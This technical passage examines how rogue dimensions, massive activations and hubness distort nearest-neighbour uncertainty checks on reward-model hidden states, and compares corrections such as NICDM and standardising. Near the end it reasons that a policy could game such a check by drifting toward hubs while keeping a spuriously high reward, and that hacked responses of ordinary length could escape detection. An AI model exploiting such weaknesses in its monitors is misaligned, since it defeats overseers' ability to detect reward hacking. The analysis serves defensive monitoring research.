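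The other coordinates still held their information. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines between words with human similarity ratings on four datasets, after averaging each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising, which gives every coordinate a mean of zero and the same variance, improved the agreement in every layer except BERT's early ones. After standardising, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones or better, whereas earlier work had found that the last layers lost this kind of information.

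Centring alone helped in most layers but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance. Subtracting the mean and the top seven principal components worked less reliably and gave poor results in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector helped everywhere, but often less than standardising. These tests concern word meanings, so they don't show that standardising makes a distance better at detecting unfamiliar responses.

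Rogue dimensions also occur in newer models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times above the median in every transformer it examined, including Gemma-2 and Qwen-3-14B. They may not dominate as completely as in XLNet. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that after centring, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together held about 19%. That 9% is far more than an equal share, which would be 0.02% in a model with 4,096 coordinates, but the other coordinates still account for most of the Euclidean distance.

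### Massive activations

A common definition, from a 2024 paper, counts a value as a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same token's hidden state. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, applied this test to 24 open models and found massive activations in 20 of them. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B has a value of 7,968 but fails the test, because the median magnitude in that hidden state is 13.9 and the ratio is only about 570.

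A rogue dimension is a pattern across a whole sample, while a massive activation occurs at particular tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard picture, in which the extreme values appear at a few tokens, in a few fixed coordinates and only in the intermediate layers. These coordinates spike together, and their values stay in nearly constant ratios. The tokens are almost always the first token or delimiters such as full stops and newlines.

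A massive activation can still produce a rogue dimension if the sample includes the tokens where it occurs. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 17,000 in some coordinate and the others have values near zero. The variance of that coordinate is then about 0.01 × 0.99 × 17,000², or 2.9 million. If each of 4,095 other coordinates has a standard deviation of 3, their variances add up to about 37,000. The first coordinate would therefore account for almost 99% of the total variance, even though only one token in 100 has an unusual value there.

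This may explain some of the extreme measurements of unequal variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large activations in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, only one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance at those depths. Models whose activations rose gradually to 30 or 40 in the last layers, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds. Qwen3-8B has activations as large as 17,664, and two components held 98% of its variance in Holmström and colleagues' measurements. A small number of tokens could plausibly have produced that result, though nobody has shown this. Some of Timkey and van Schijndel's results for GPT-2 may have the same cause, since one token in every 128-token passage was a first token.

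### How a massive activation forms

A transformer layer consists of two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. In most current models, each block reads a normalised copy of the hidden state and adds its output to the original:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F\big(\text{RMSNorm}(h)\big), \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

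RMSNorm rescales every hidden state to length $\sqrt{d}$, then usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, the gain. Each block adds its output to the hidden state $h$, so a large value in a coordinate of $h$ stays until a later block cancels it.

Sun and colleagues traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. It begins with the first token, which can attend only to itself because no tokens precede it. The attention block therefore applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's hidden state towards a trigger direction $s$, almost regardless of which token it is. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position. Delimiters can also produce massive activations, because some attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer) make them attend mostly to themselves.

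An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever points in the trigger direction. For each coordinate $k$ that spikes, its output is approximately

$$F_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised hidden state, $s$ has length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between them and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant set by the block's weights. The square makes the effect very selective. A token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.9 gets an output about 2,000 times larger than one whose cosine is 0.02. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, which is why they spike together in fixed ratios.

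The spike then stays in the hidden state through most of the network, because the later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel the spike by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B, the last of the 64 blocks does this.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that the values emerge abruptly. In Qwen3-4B, they appeared in layer 7, where the normalisation gains and the feed-forward block amplified the first token. Its hidden state then kept nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers.

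Researchers still disagree about the details of the trigger. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation from earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models. It reports that in Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input controls the spike, which appears once that coordinate passes a threshold.

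Chance seems to largely determine which coordinates develop the spikes. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. None of the three largest coordinates in one run were among the three largest in the others. In one run they followed closely, the eventual top three were already in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps, and their share of the token's squared length later grew from 55% to 99%. A list of coordinates to ignore therefore applies only to the model it came from. It might also work for a reward model trained from that model, since the coordinates settle so early, but this is an inference.

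### Attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur at the same tokens as attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention despite carrying little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of attention sinks. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that each token's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no earlier token is relevant, the weight goes to a token with little content, where it does no harm.

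Normalisation connects the two phenomena. In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates and a length of 11,000, almost all of it from two coordinates, RMSNorm shrinks an ordinary coordinate of 3 to about 0.017. The large coordinates keep their ratios, so the normalised vector is nearly the same for every spiking token. The attention block therefore receives an almost constant vector at the first token of every text, and individual heads can learn to direct their unused attention to that token.

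Shi and colleagues regard attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations because, in their model, the sinks appeared in the layer after the spike. Sun and colleagues tested this dependence more directly by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. In the table, perplexity measures prediction error (lower is better), and the sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are.

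| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with attention inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
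| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Queries and keys are the vectors that an attention head compares to decide how much weight each token gets. Attention sinks survived when extra normalisation removed most of the massive activations, so sinks don't require them. The last row shows the reverse, with very large activations but few sinks. Massive activations may still produce the sinks in standard models, which would reconcile these results with what Shi and colleagues observed.

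Training may also explain the large values. The first token collects gradients from every later token that attends to it, and a large hidden state keeps those gradients small, because the gradient that passes back through a normalisation layer is inversely proportional to the size of the hidden state. McClendon and colleagues tested this relationship by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the hidden state's overall size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, whichever coordinate they removed.

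### Sizes and suppression in current open models

Chen and colleagues ran all their models on the same 5,000 texts and recorded the largest activation anywhere in each network. These peaks ranged from about 120 to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Larger models within a family usually had larger peaks, but size explains only part of the variation. Qwen3-32B reached 35,328, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with nearly as many parameters, reached 1,512. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. A similar pair from the Qwen3.5 family differed by a factor of 14, but two pairs are too few to establish that the architecture is the cause.

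The newer Qwen3.5 models generally have much smaller peaks than Qwen3, and attention gates may be part of the reason. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen3.5 family. These models alternate standard attention with mechanisms that use less compute and a fixed amount of memory. Massive activations rose just before each standard attention layer and often fell again after it, instead of lasting through most of the network. In models they trained themselves, adding gates to the standard attention layers made the peaks considerably smaller but did not remove them, and Qwen3.5 still has peaks even though it has such gates. The effect was stronger in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where gates practically eliminated the peaks.

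Weight decay, a standard training rule that pulls weights towards zero, also limits the spikes. In McClendon and colleagues' small models, the peak was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would halve the peak. Fine-tuning seems to have less effect. Chen and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered the peak of Qwen2.5-32B from 30,848 to 22,144 but left the 1.5B and 7B versions nearly unchanged. The changes were mainly in the late layers. Reward-model training is similar to instruction tuning, so it probably also leaves the spikes in the middle layers intact.

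These measures act during training or change the architecture. Deleting massive activations from a finished model can seriously damage it. Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero at the input to each standard attention layer. Mean accuracy across six models and ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Deleting four random coordinates made little difference in the two models where they tried it. A developer who wants to exclude massive activations from a distance calculation should therefore delete them only from a copy of the hidden state.

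### What reaches the scored token

A reward model's scalar head is usually applied to the last token after one final normalisation layer. Massive activations are unlikely to appear there directly because they mostly occur at the first token and, in many models, are gone by the last layer. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that, in language models adapted for speech recognition, massive activations appeared only at sink tokens and never in the first or last layer.

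Neither reason always holds. The scored token may itself be a delimiter, such as a newline or a special marker that ends the response. Chen and colleagues also found that in Gemma and Qwen3.5 models the largest values often grew gradually with depth and peaked in the later layers, which doesn't fit an early spike followed by a late cancellation. They measured all tokens together, so their results don't show how large the values are at the last token.

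Massive activations can also affect the scored token indirectly. If attention heads at the scored token put weight on the first token, they add a vector that is nearly the same for every text. This would contribute to the mean offset, which centring removes. The contribution may be small, since some researchers think that attention sinks absorb attention without adding much to the output.

Rogue dimensions are a greater concern than massive activations, because they can occur at any token and survive the final normalisation. RMSNorm divides all coordinates of a hidden state by the same number, so a coordinate that is 50 times larger than the others is still 50 times larger after the division. Only the learned gains can change this ratio, and they can increase or decrease it.

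In *DINOv3* (2025), a large image model, a few coordinates grew with depth and were largest in the output layer. The final normalisation had learned to shrink them substantially. McClendon and colleagues saw a milder version of this inside a small language model. The normalisation gain for the largest coordinate was 0.69, against a median of about 1.25, so a coordinate 50 times larger than the rest would still be about 28 times larger afterwards. But *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that gains can also create outliers. In all the language models it examined, unusually large coordinates first appeared after the first layer's normalisation, and it traced them to the learned gains.

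Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates by changing the parameters of a normalisation layer, which implies that their last-layer hidden states had already passed through one. Without learned parameters, no coordinate of a normalised vector with 768 coordinates can exceed $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28, so the learned parameters must account for much of the size of XLNet's coordinate with a mean of 180. Among newer models, the largest value that Chen and colleagues found anywhere in Qwen3.5-0.8B was 122, in the output of the final normalisation layer. This was about 55 times the median in the same vector. A reward model built on that network could also have such a coordinate.

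The effect of a rogue dimension on distances between responses would depend on how much it varies at the scored token. The earlier measurements mixed full stops, first tokens and ordinary words. Reward models often score the same end marker in every response, so a coordinate that mainly responds to the type of token would be nearly constant. It would inflate cosines but mostly cancel in Euclidean distances. This is an inference from how rogue dimensions behave in language models, and it is easy to check by computing the mean and variance of each coordinate over the scored tokens of the reference set.

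### Averages over tokens

Some distance checks use the average of all the token vectors in a text instead of the last one. This average includes the first token's massive activation. With a value of 17,664, as in Qwen3-8B, the first token adds 177 to one coordinate of the average for a 100-token text but only 44 for a 400-token text, a difference of about 132. If each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 across texts, together they add about 8,200 to the average squared distance between two such texts, while this coordinate adds about 17,500. About two-thirds of the squared distance would then come from the difference in length.

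The calculation is only an illustration, but the direction of the effect follows from the arithmetic. The effect complicates detecting reward hacking, because hacked responses are often long. A distance-based check would flag a long but honest response as unfamiliar and miss a hacked response of ordinary length.

The problem is worst in the middle layers, where the spikes are largest. After the final normalisation, but before the gains are applied, no coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector can exceed 64, so one token can add at most 0.64 to a coordinate's average over 100 tokens. Averaging over only the response leaves out the first token, which belongs to the prompt and is the most reliable source of spikes. Delimiters inside the response can still spike, and a response full of short lines and lists has more delimiters.

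## Hubness, or points that are near everything

A nearest-neighbour score works only if a short distance to a reference point means the new response resembles that reference response. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points (hubs) are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many points (antihubs) are among the nearest neighbours of almost none. This happens even without rogue dimensions or a mean offset, as in a perfectly round cloud of points centred on the origin.

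### Counting how often a point is a neighbour

For a point $x$ in a set of $n$ points, the k-occurrence $N_k(x)$ is the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Every point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours, so the $n$ neighbour lists have $nk$ places, and the average of $N_k$ is always $k$. If some points (hubs) appear in many more than $k$ lists, others (antihubs) must therefore appear in fewer. For example, 10,000 points with $k = 10$ have 100,000 places. If 100 hubs appear in 500 lists each, they fill half of the places, and the other 9,900 points appear in about five lists on average.

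Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012) point out in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* that hubs also make neighbour relations one-sided. A hub may be among the ten nearest neighbours of 500 points, but at most ten of those points can be among its own ten nearest neighbours.

The standard measure of hubness is the skewness of $N_k$,

$$S = \frac{E\big[(N_k - k)^3\big]}{\sigma^3},$$

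where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $N_k$. Skewness is 0 if the distribution is symmetric and positive if a few points have very high counts. The paper that established hubness as a general problem, *Hubs in Space* by Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), computed it for 10,000 random points with $k = 5$ and Euclidean distance:

| Dimensions | Gaussian points | Uniform points in a cube |
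|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 2.06 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 19.21 | 5.45 |

Radovanović and colleagues also examined 50 real datasets and found a rank correlation of 0.62 between skewness and the number of coordinates. The datasets often had less hubness than their number of coordinates would suggest, because the coordinates are correlated. One dataset of handwritten digits has 216 coordinates but an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 8, and its skewness was 0.83.

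### Why central points are everyone's neighbours

Hubs follow from the formula for squared distance. Take the mean of the reference set as the origin, which leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged. For a query $y$ and a candidate neighbour $x$,

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,x \cdot y + \|y\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which of them are nearest. The dot product depends on how well the query and candidate match. But $\|x\|^2$ depends only on the candidate, and it is small for a reference point close to the mean, which lowers that point's distance to every query.

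For a standard Gaussian (independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1) in $d$ dimensions, $\|x\|^2$ has a variance of $2d$. If the query is typical, with $\|y\|^2 = d$, the term $2\,x \cdot y$ has a variance of $4d$. The two terms are uncorrelated, so the squared distance has a variance of $6d$ across candidates, and $\|x\|^2$ accounts for a third of it.

Even a third matters, because the nearest of 10,000 candidates comes from the extreme tail of the distribution, where a small advantage has a large effect. In 100 dimensions $\|x\|^2$ averages 100, and about one point in a hundred is below 70. By my calculation, a point at 70 is the nearest neighbour of roughly 12 others on average, while a point at 100 is the nearest neighbour of 0.2. In three dimensions the same 10,000 points are packed so densely that a query's nearest neighbours are all close to it and at about the same distance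 from the mean, so the advantage disappears.

High dimension alone does not produce hubs, though. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) drew 20,000 points in 32 dimensions and found hubs when the points were Gaussian but none when they were spread uniformly over a sphere. They favour a 2013 explanation that hubs come from differences in density. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where the data are denser, so points in the densest regions appear in the most neighbour lists. A uniformly covered sphere has no denser side. On this account, adding data would not eliminate hubs, and neither would deleting the existing ones, because the next most central points would replace them.

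Real data usually form several clusters, and a hub is then close to the center of its own cluster. In a molecular dataset studied by Radovanović and colleagues, $N_{10}$ correlated at −0.38 with distance from the overall mean but at −0.75 with distance from the nearest cluster mean.

### Length normalisation and the mean offset

Length normalisation sets every $\|x\|$ to 1. If the cloud is round and centred on the origin, this removes the advantage that points near the centre have in being close to other points. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) reports that normalisation lowered the skewness for high-dimensional Gaussian points from 11.62 to 0.37. Radovanović and colleagues also found that Gaussian data compared by cosine were an exception to the general pattern.

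A mean offset again favours some candidates, whatever they are compared with. Let $m$ be the mean of the normalised vectors, and write $x = m + z$ and $y = m + z'$. As in the earlier formula for a mean offset, the dot product $x \cdot y$ contains the term $m \cdot z$, which depends only on the candidate, as $\|x\|^2$ did before. This term raises the cosine with every other vector for candidates that point closer to the mean direction. If the average cosine is $a$, a vector exactly along the mean direction has an average cosine of $\sqrt{a}$ with the others, which is 0.95 when $a = 0.9$ and 0.5 when $a = 0.25$.

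Centring before length normalisation removes this term, but uneven density on the sphere can still produce hubs.

A transformer's final RMSNorm layer also equalises lengths, apart from the effect of the learned gains. The hidden states that a reward model scores may therefore differ little in length. If so, most of their hubs would come from the offset and from uneven density.

### Hubs among hidden states

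The measurements closest to the reward-model case come from *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* by Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025). They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections, ran five language models on them and compared the final-layer hidden states of the last tokens. They counted a point as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others, ten times the average. The results for one collection, a sample of the web and other sources called Pile10k, were:

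| Model | Hubs | Largest $N_{10}$ | Hubs after length normalisation | Largest $N_{10}$ after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 887 | 156 | 455 |
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 2,723 | 201 | 596 |
| OPT-6.7B | 181 | 700 | 180 | 707 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 279 | 34 | 164 |
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 220 | 41 | 220 |

If neighbours were assigned at random, a count of 100 would practically never occur. Length normalisation helped in Pythia, Mistral and Llama but changed almost nothing in OPT and OLMo, presumably because their final hidden states already had nearly equal lengths. (I leave out skewness because the figure for Mistral after normalisation is 70.69 on all three collections, which looks like an error.)

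Nielsen and colleagues inspected the passages around the hubs and found that most had little to do with the hubs in meaning. They call such hubs nuisance hubs. One of Llama's top hubs was a run of hexadecimal numbers, and several of Mistral's were garbled text.

Hubness also changed with training. Pythia had no hubs on Pile10k after 512 steps, 77 after 4,000 and 484 after 64,000, but the final model had 404. The number of coordinates stayed the same, so it can't explain the increase. The counts could be higher or lower in a reward model, because these are ordinary language models and the passages ended at arbitrary words, while a reward model often reads its score from the same end marker.

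### Hubs in search and image embeddings

Sentence-BERT models are BERT-style models that produce one vector for a whole text. Nielsen and Hansen trained 540 of them, varying the base model, the distance used in training, the normalisation and the random seed. They also tested four that others had trained on far more data. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, the four had skewness values between 6.6 and 11.5. On two other datasets the values were about 2. All four had been trained on one of those two datasets, so Nielsen and Hansen suspect that training on a dataset lowers its hubness. If so, a reward model may have few hubs on its own preference data and more on other responses.

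The 20 Newsgroups collection contains 268 posts that are empty or consist only of spaces, and some of them were hubs. Ten were each among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 other posts, while 252 were not among the ten nearest neighbours of any other post.

In these studies, each point's neighbours come from the same set as the point itself. A reliability check compares new responses with a fixed reference set, which is more like search. *HypRAG* (Madhu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) searched 100,000 passages from the MS MARCO collection with 6,980 queries and kept the top ten results for each. With an ordinary Euclidean model that averages token vectors, the skewness was 71.3, and 74.3% of the passages never appeared in any result. The queries return only 69,800 results in total, so at least 30% of the passages must be missing, and about 50% would be if each result were a random passage.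 The paper's own model, which uses a curved space instead of a Euclidean one, had a skewness of 17.0 and never returned 61.6% of the passages. A variant that used a single token's vector did much worse than either, with only 2,550 passages making up all the results.

Salvy and colleagues tested four image encoders on four image collections with $k = 5$, and reported two measures that are easier to interpret than skewness. The first is how often the top 1% of points appear in neighbour lists, relative to the average point, and the second is the share of points that appear in none. Without hubness, the first would be slightly above 2 and the second below 1%. The mildest case was DINOv2 on ImageNet, with values of 4.4 and 10%. The worst was VGG16, an older network, on photographs of bedrooms, with values of 16.6 and 31%. DINOv3 is newer than DINOv2 but has four times as many coordinates, and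 its hubness was higher on every collection.

Artificial points provide the most direct evidence that central positions attract neighbours. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how easily someone could flood a search system with unwanted results. The vectors they added at the centres of clusters made up only 1% of the collection but took 30–77% of the top-ten places, depending on the dataset and the embedding model. Almost no real vectors lie that close to a centre, so the added ones had little competition.

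### Hubs that belong there

Nielsen and colleagues argue that a hub is not always a distortion. They mainly study next-token prediction, where a model compares the hidden state of a passage with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. They treated $1 - p$ as a distance, where $p$ is the probability of the token, so a passage's ten nearest neighbours are its ten most probable next tokens. Skewness was above 40 in all five models, and in each model at least one token was among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 10,000 of the 50,000 passages.

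These hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break, which can follow many passages. The hubs' k-occurrences had rank correlations of at least 0.63 with the tokens' frequencies in the text collection. In Pythia on Pile10k the correlation was 0.71, but it was only 0.25 with frequencies from a collection of novels, so the hubs depended on the type of text. Pythia's top prediction was also right more often when it was a hub (39%) than when it was not (28%), and removing such hubs would make the predictions worse.

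They also prove that these distances concentrate, or all become nearly equal as the dimension grows, only if the model gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities. Euclidean distances, by contrast, often concentrate. In a 300-dimensional Gaussian, for example, most pairs of points are about 25 apart and almost none are closer than 20, so slight differences decide which point is nearest.

Hubs can also be useful in search. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) finds frequently visited points in a graph built from MS MARCO queries, and argues that a search algorithm travels through them to reach the right region quickly.

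The same paper still classes hubs among hidden states as a nuisance, but its dissent means that high skewness alone doesn't prove there is a problem. If a reference set contains many polite refusals, a typical refusal might be a hub, and a new refusal should be close to it. To tell whether a hub reflects real similarity or is a nuisance, a developer has to read some of the responses that have it as a neighbour.

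### Local scaling, mutual proximity and CSLS

Most corrections replace the distance with one that takes account of how close each point usually is to its neighbours. Local scaling uses

$$\text{LS}(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,y)^2}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}\right),$$

where $d(x,y)$ is the original distance and $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A higher value means a closer match. A hub tends to have a small $\sigma$, so another point must be especially close to it to count as a neighbour. A variant called NICDM, which Schnitzer and colleagues prefer because it is more stable, divides the distance itself:

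$$d'(x,y) = \frac{d(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mu_x \mu_y}},$$

where $\mu_x$ is the average distance from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours.

CSLS (cross-domain similarity local scaling) applies the same idea to cosines:

$$\text{CSLS}(x,y) = 2\cos(x,y) - r(x) - r(y).$$

Here $r(x)$ is the average cosine between $x$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours. Researchers introduced CSLS in 2018 to match words across languages, so in the original version a word's neighbours come from the other language.

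Mutual proximity uses all the distances instead of a neighbourhood. In its simplest form it is the share of points $j$ that are farther from $x$ than $y$ is, and also farther from $y$ than $x$ is:

$$\text{MP}(x,y) = \frac{\big|\{j : d(x,j) > d(x,y)\} \cap \{j : d(y,j) > d(x,y)\}\big|}{n}.$$

Both conditions must hold, so a hub close to $y$ gets a low value if many other points are even closer to the hub.

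A small example shows NICDM at work. Suppose a new response $y$ is at distance 10 from a hub and 11 from an ordinary reference point. The hub's own neighbours are on average 8 away from it, and the ordinary point's are 12 away. By plain distance, the hub is nearer. With $k = 2$, these two points are the neighbours of $y$, so $\mu_y = 10.5$ and the corrected distances are

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{8 \times 10.5}} \approx 1.09 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{11}{\sqrt{12 \times 10.5}} \approx 0.98.$$

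The ordinary point is now nearer to $y$ than the hub is. This makes sense because $y$ is as close to the ordinary point as that point's usual neighbours are, but farther from the hub than the hub's usual neighbours are.

Salvy and colleagues compared the corrections on image and audio embeddings. The table gives averages.

| Correction | Frequency of the top 1% of points, relative to average | Antihubs |
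|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Length normalisation | 6.0 | 12% |
| Mutual proximity, Gaussian version | 4.5 | 8% |
| Local scaling | 4.1 | 5% |
| CSLS | 3.2 | 4% |
| NICDM | 3.1 | 3% |
| NICDM, repeated until all $\mu$ are equal | 1.7 | 0% |

Applying NICDM repeatedly worked best in all 17 combinations of encoder and dataset. Schnitzer and colleagues had applied it only once, saying that repetition added very little. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) implements several of the other methods, including approximations whose computation grows in proportion to the number of points instead of its square.

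Reducing hubness improves nearest neighbours in some cases but not all. Nielsen and Hansen first replaced each coordinate's values with normally distributed ones in the same order, then applied length normalisation and mutual proximity. On 20 Newsgroups, the skewness of the four models with more training data fell to about 2, and the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell by 7–9%, for instance from 31.8% to 28.9%. On the two datasets that had little hubness to begin with, the error hardly changed. The first step also removes rogue dimensions, so the reduction in hubness may not account for the whole improvement. In *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), which used embeddings of written descriptions of piano performances, mutual proximity lowered the precision of neighbour lists shorter than the neighbourhood size chosen for the correction.

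Li and colleagues tested simpler transformations against their artificial points. With one embedding model, the points filled 53–77% of the top-ten places. Centring followed by length normalisation cut this to 2–12%, but recall fell to 59–77%. Standardising kept recall at 86–90%, but the artificial points still filled 65–83% of the places.

### Errors in a nearest-neighbour score

A hub in the reference set can give an unfamiliar response a short neighbour distance. The blank forum posts suggest that a few empty or truncated responses in the reference set could become hubs. A strange new response may then have one of them as its nearest neighbour and get a low uncertainty score. A larger $k$ helps against a single hub because the score then depends on other points too, but it does not help against a group of ten or twenty. Removing empty and truncated responses from the reference set is worthwhile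 in any case.

A new hidden state that itself lies near the centre is a more serious problem. In the Gaussian example with 100 dimensions and 10,000 reference points, a typical familiar point is about 10.9 from its nearest neighbour. A point exactly at the mean is only about 7.4 from its nearest neighbour, although practically no familiar point lies near the mean. On a nearest-neighbour score, the point at the mean would therefore look more familiar than the familiar points. The unfamiliar images in Sun, Ming and colleagues' experiments had shorter vectors than the familiar ones, which could cause this error if the mean is close to the origin.

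Whether the mean is closer to a typical point than that point's nearest neighbour depends on the effective number of dimensions and the size of the reference set. For 10,000 Gaussian points, I estimate that this starts to happen at about 60 equally used dimensions. Coskun and colleagues' results imply effective ranks of about 17 to 50, which are below this threshold. But the threshold is lower for the centre of a cluster, because it is compared with far fewer points. In Li and colleagues' experiments with clusters of about 100 real text embeddings, at least 84% of the vectors by Euclidean distance and 74% by cosine were closer to the cluster's centre than to any other real vector.

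An antihub causes the opposite error, because it can look novel even though it is ordinary. In the same Gaussian example, a familiar point with $\|y\|^2 = 130$ is about 11.8 from its nearest neighbour, compared with 9.9 for a point from the same distribution with $\|y\|^2 = 70$. If a threshold accepts 95% of familiar responses, the 5% it rejects will mostly be on the outside of the cloud. A distance penalty will push the policy away from these outer responses whether or not their rewards are accurate.

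Some measures of image quality depend on whether a generated image lies close enough to real ones, much as a reliability check depends on whether a new response lies close to the reference set. Salvy and colleagues first tested such measures on artificial data in which the real and generated points did not overlap, so every measure should have given 0. In high dimensions none of the standard measures did, because generated points appeared closer to real points than the real points were to each other. They then correlated one measure with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. With DINOv3 embeddings, their hub correction raised the correlation on three datasets, from 0.82 to 0.95, from 0.67 to 0.82 and from 0.94 to 0.97. On a dataset of faces the correlations were not significant.

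A correction can also erase the signal that a reliability check needs. Suppose the new response in the earlier example moves away until it is 20 from the hub and 21 from the ordinary point. Its average neighbour distance $\mu_y$ rises to 20.5, and its corrected distance to the ordinary point is $21/\sqrt{12 \times 20.5} \approx 1.34$. The plain distance grows by 91%, but the corrected distance grows by only 37%. If the correction makes all average neighbour distances equal, a new response gets the same average as a familiar one however far away it is. Salvy and colleagues' method therefore compares the scaling that a new point needs with the scaling of its real neighbours, and rejects the point if the mismatch is larger than for 95% of real points. A simpler option is to divide only by the reference point's $\mu_x$, leaving out $\mu_y$. This handles hubs in the reference set and keeps the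 full growth in distance.

Optimisation could make these errors worse, though this is an inference that these studies did not measure. A policy trained on $r - \lambda u$, where $u$ is a nearest-neighbour distance, can score higher by lowering $u$, and responses whose hidden states lie near hubs or cluster centres have a low $u$ whatever their content. Moving a hidden state at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the reward, so a response could in principle move towards a hub in all those directions and keep a spuriously high reward. Training might then drift towards hubs, but the policy can only choose text, and perhaps no fluent text produces such a hidden state.

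A developer could look for this drift during training by recording which reference points are neighbours of the policy's responses and checking whether a few points come to dominate. Counting hubs once, with familiar responses as queries, may not be enough. Li and colleagues tested a filter that removed stored vectors that were neighbours of unusually many sample points from the same collection. When they placed artificial points at the centres of the stored clusters, the filter cut those points' share of top-ten places on one dataset from 77% to 7%. When they positioned the artificial points using queries from other datasets, the share fell only from 93% to 92%.

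## Centring, standardising, length normalisation and whitening

Developers can transform hidden states before measuring distances between them, usually by centring, standardising, length normalisation or whitening. These transformations take little compute, and they apply only to a copy of the hidden state, so the reward doesn't change. But each one discards some information, and the choice of transformation can reverse which of two responses appears more unusual.

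Suppose the hidden states in a reference set have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a mean of (50, 0) and standard deviations of 10 and 1. The set has a large mean offset, and its first coordinate is a rogue dimension. Two new responses have hidden states B = (70, 0) and C = (50, 5).

| Score | B | C | Stranger point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 20 | 5 | B |
| 1 minus the uncentred cosine with the mean | 0 | 0.005 | C |
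| Distance from the mean after standardising or whitening | 2 | 5 | C |
| The same, followed by length normalisation | 1 | 1 | Neither |

If the reference set is Gaussian, its density is about 36,000 times higher at B than at C, so C is the less familiar point, but B's reward may still be the less reliable one. For example, if the first coordinate tracks formatting and the policy has learned to exploit formatting, B is the response to worry about, and dividing its deviation by 10 hides the problem.

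### Centring and standardising

Centring subtracts the reference mean $\mu$ from every hidden state:

$$h \mapsto h - \mu.$$

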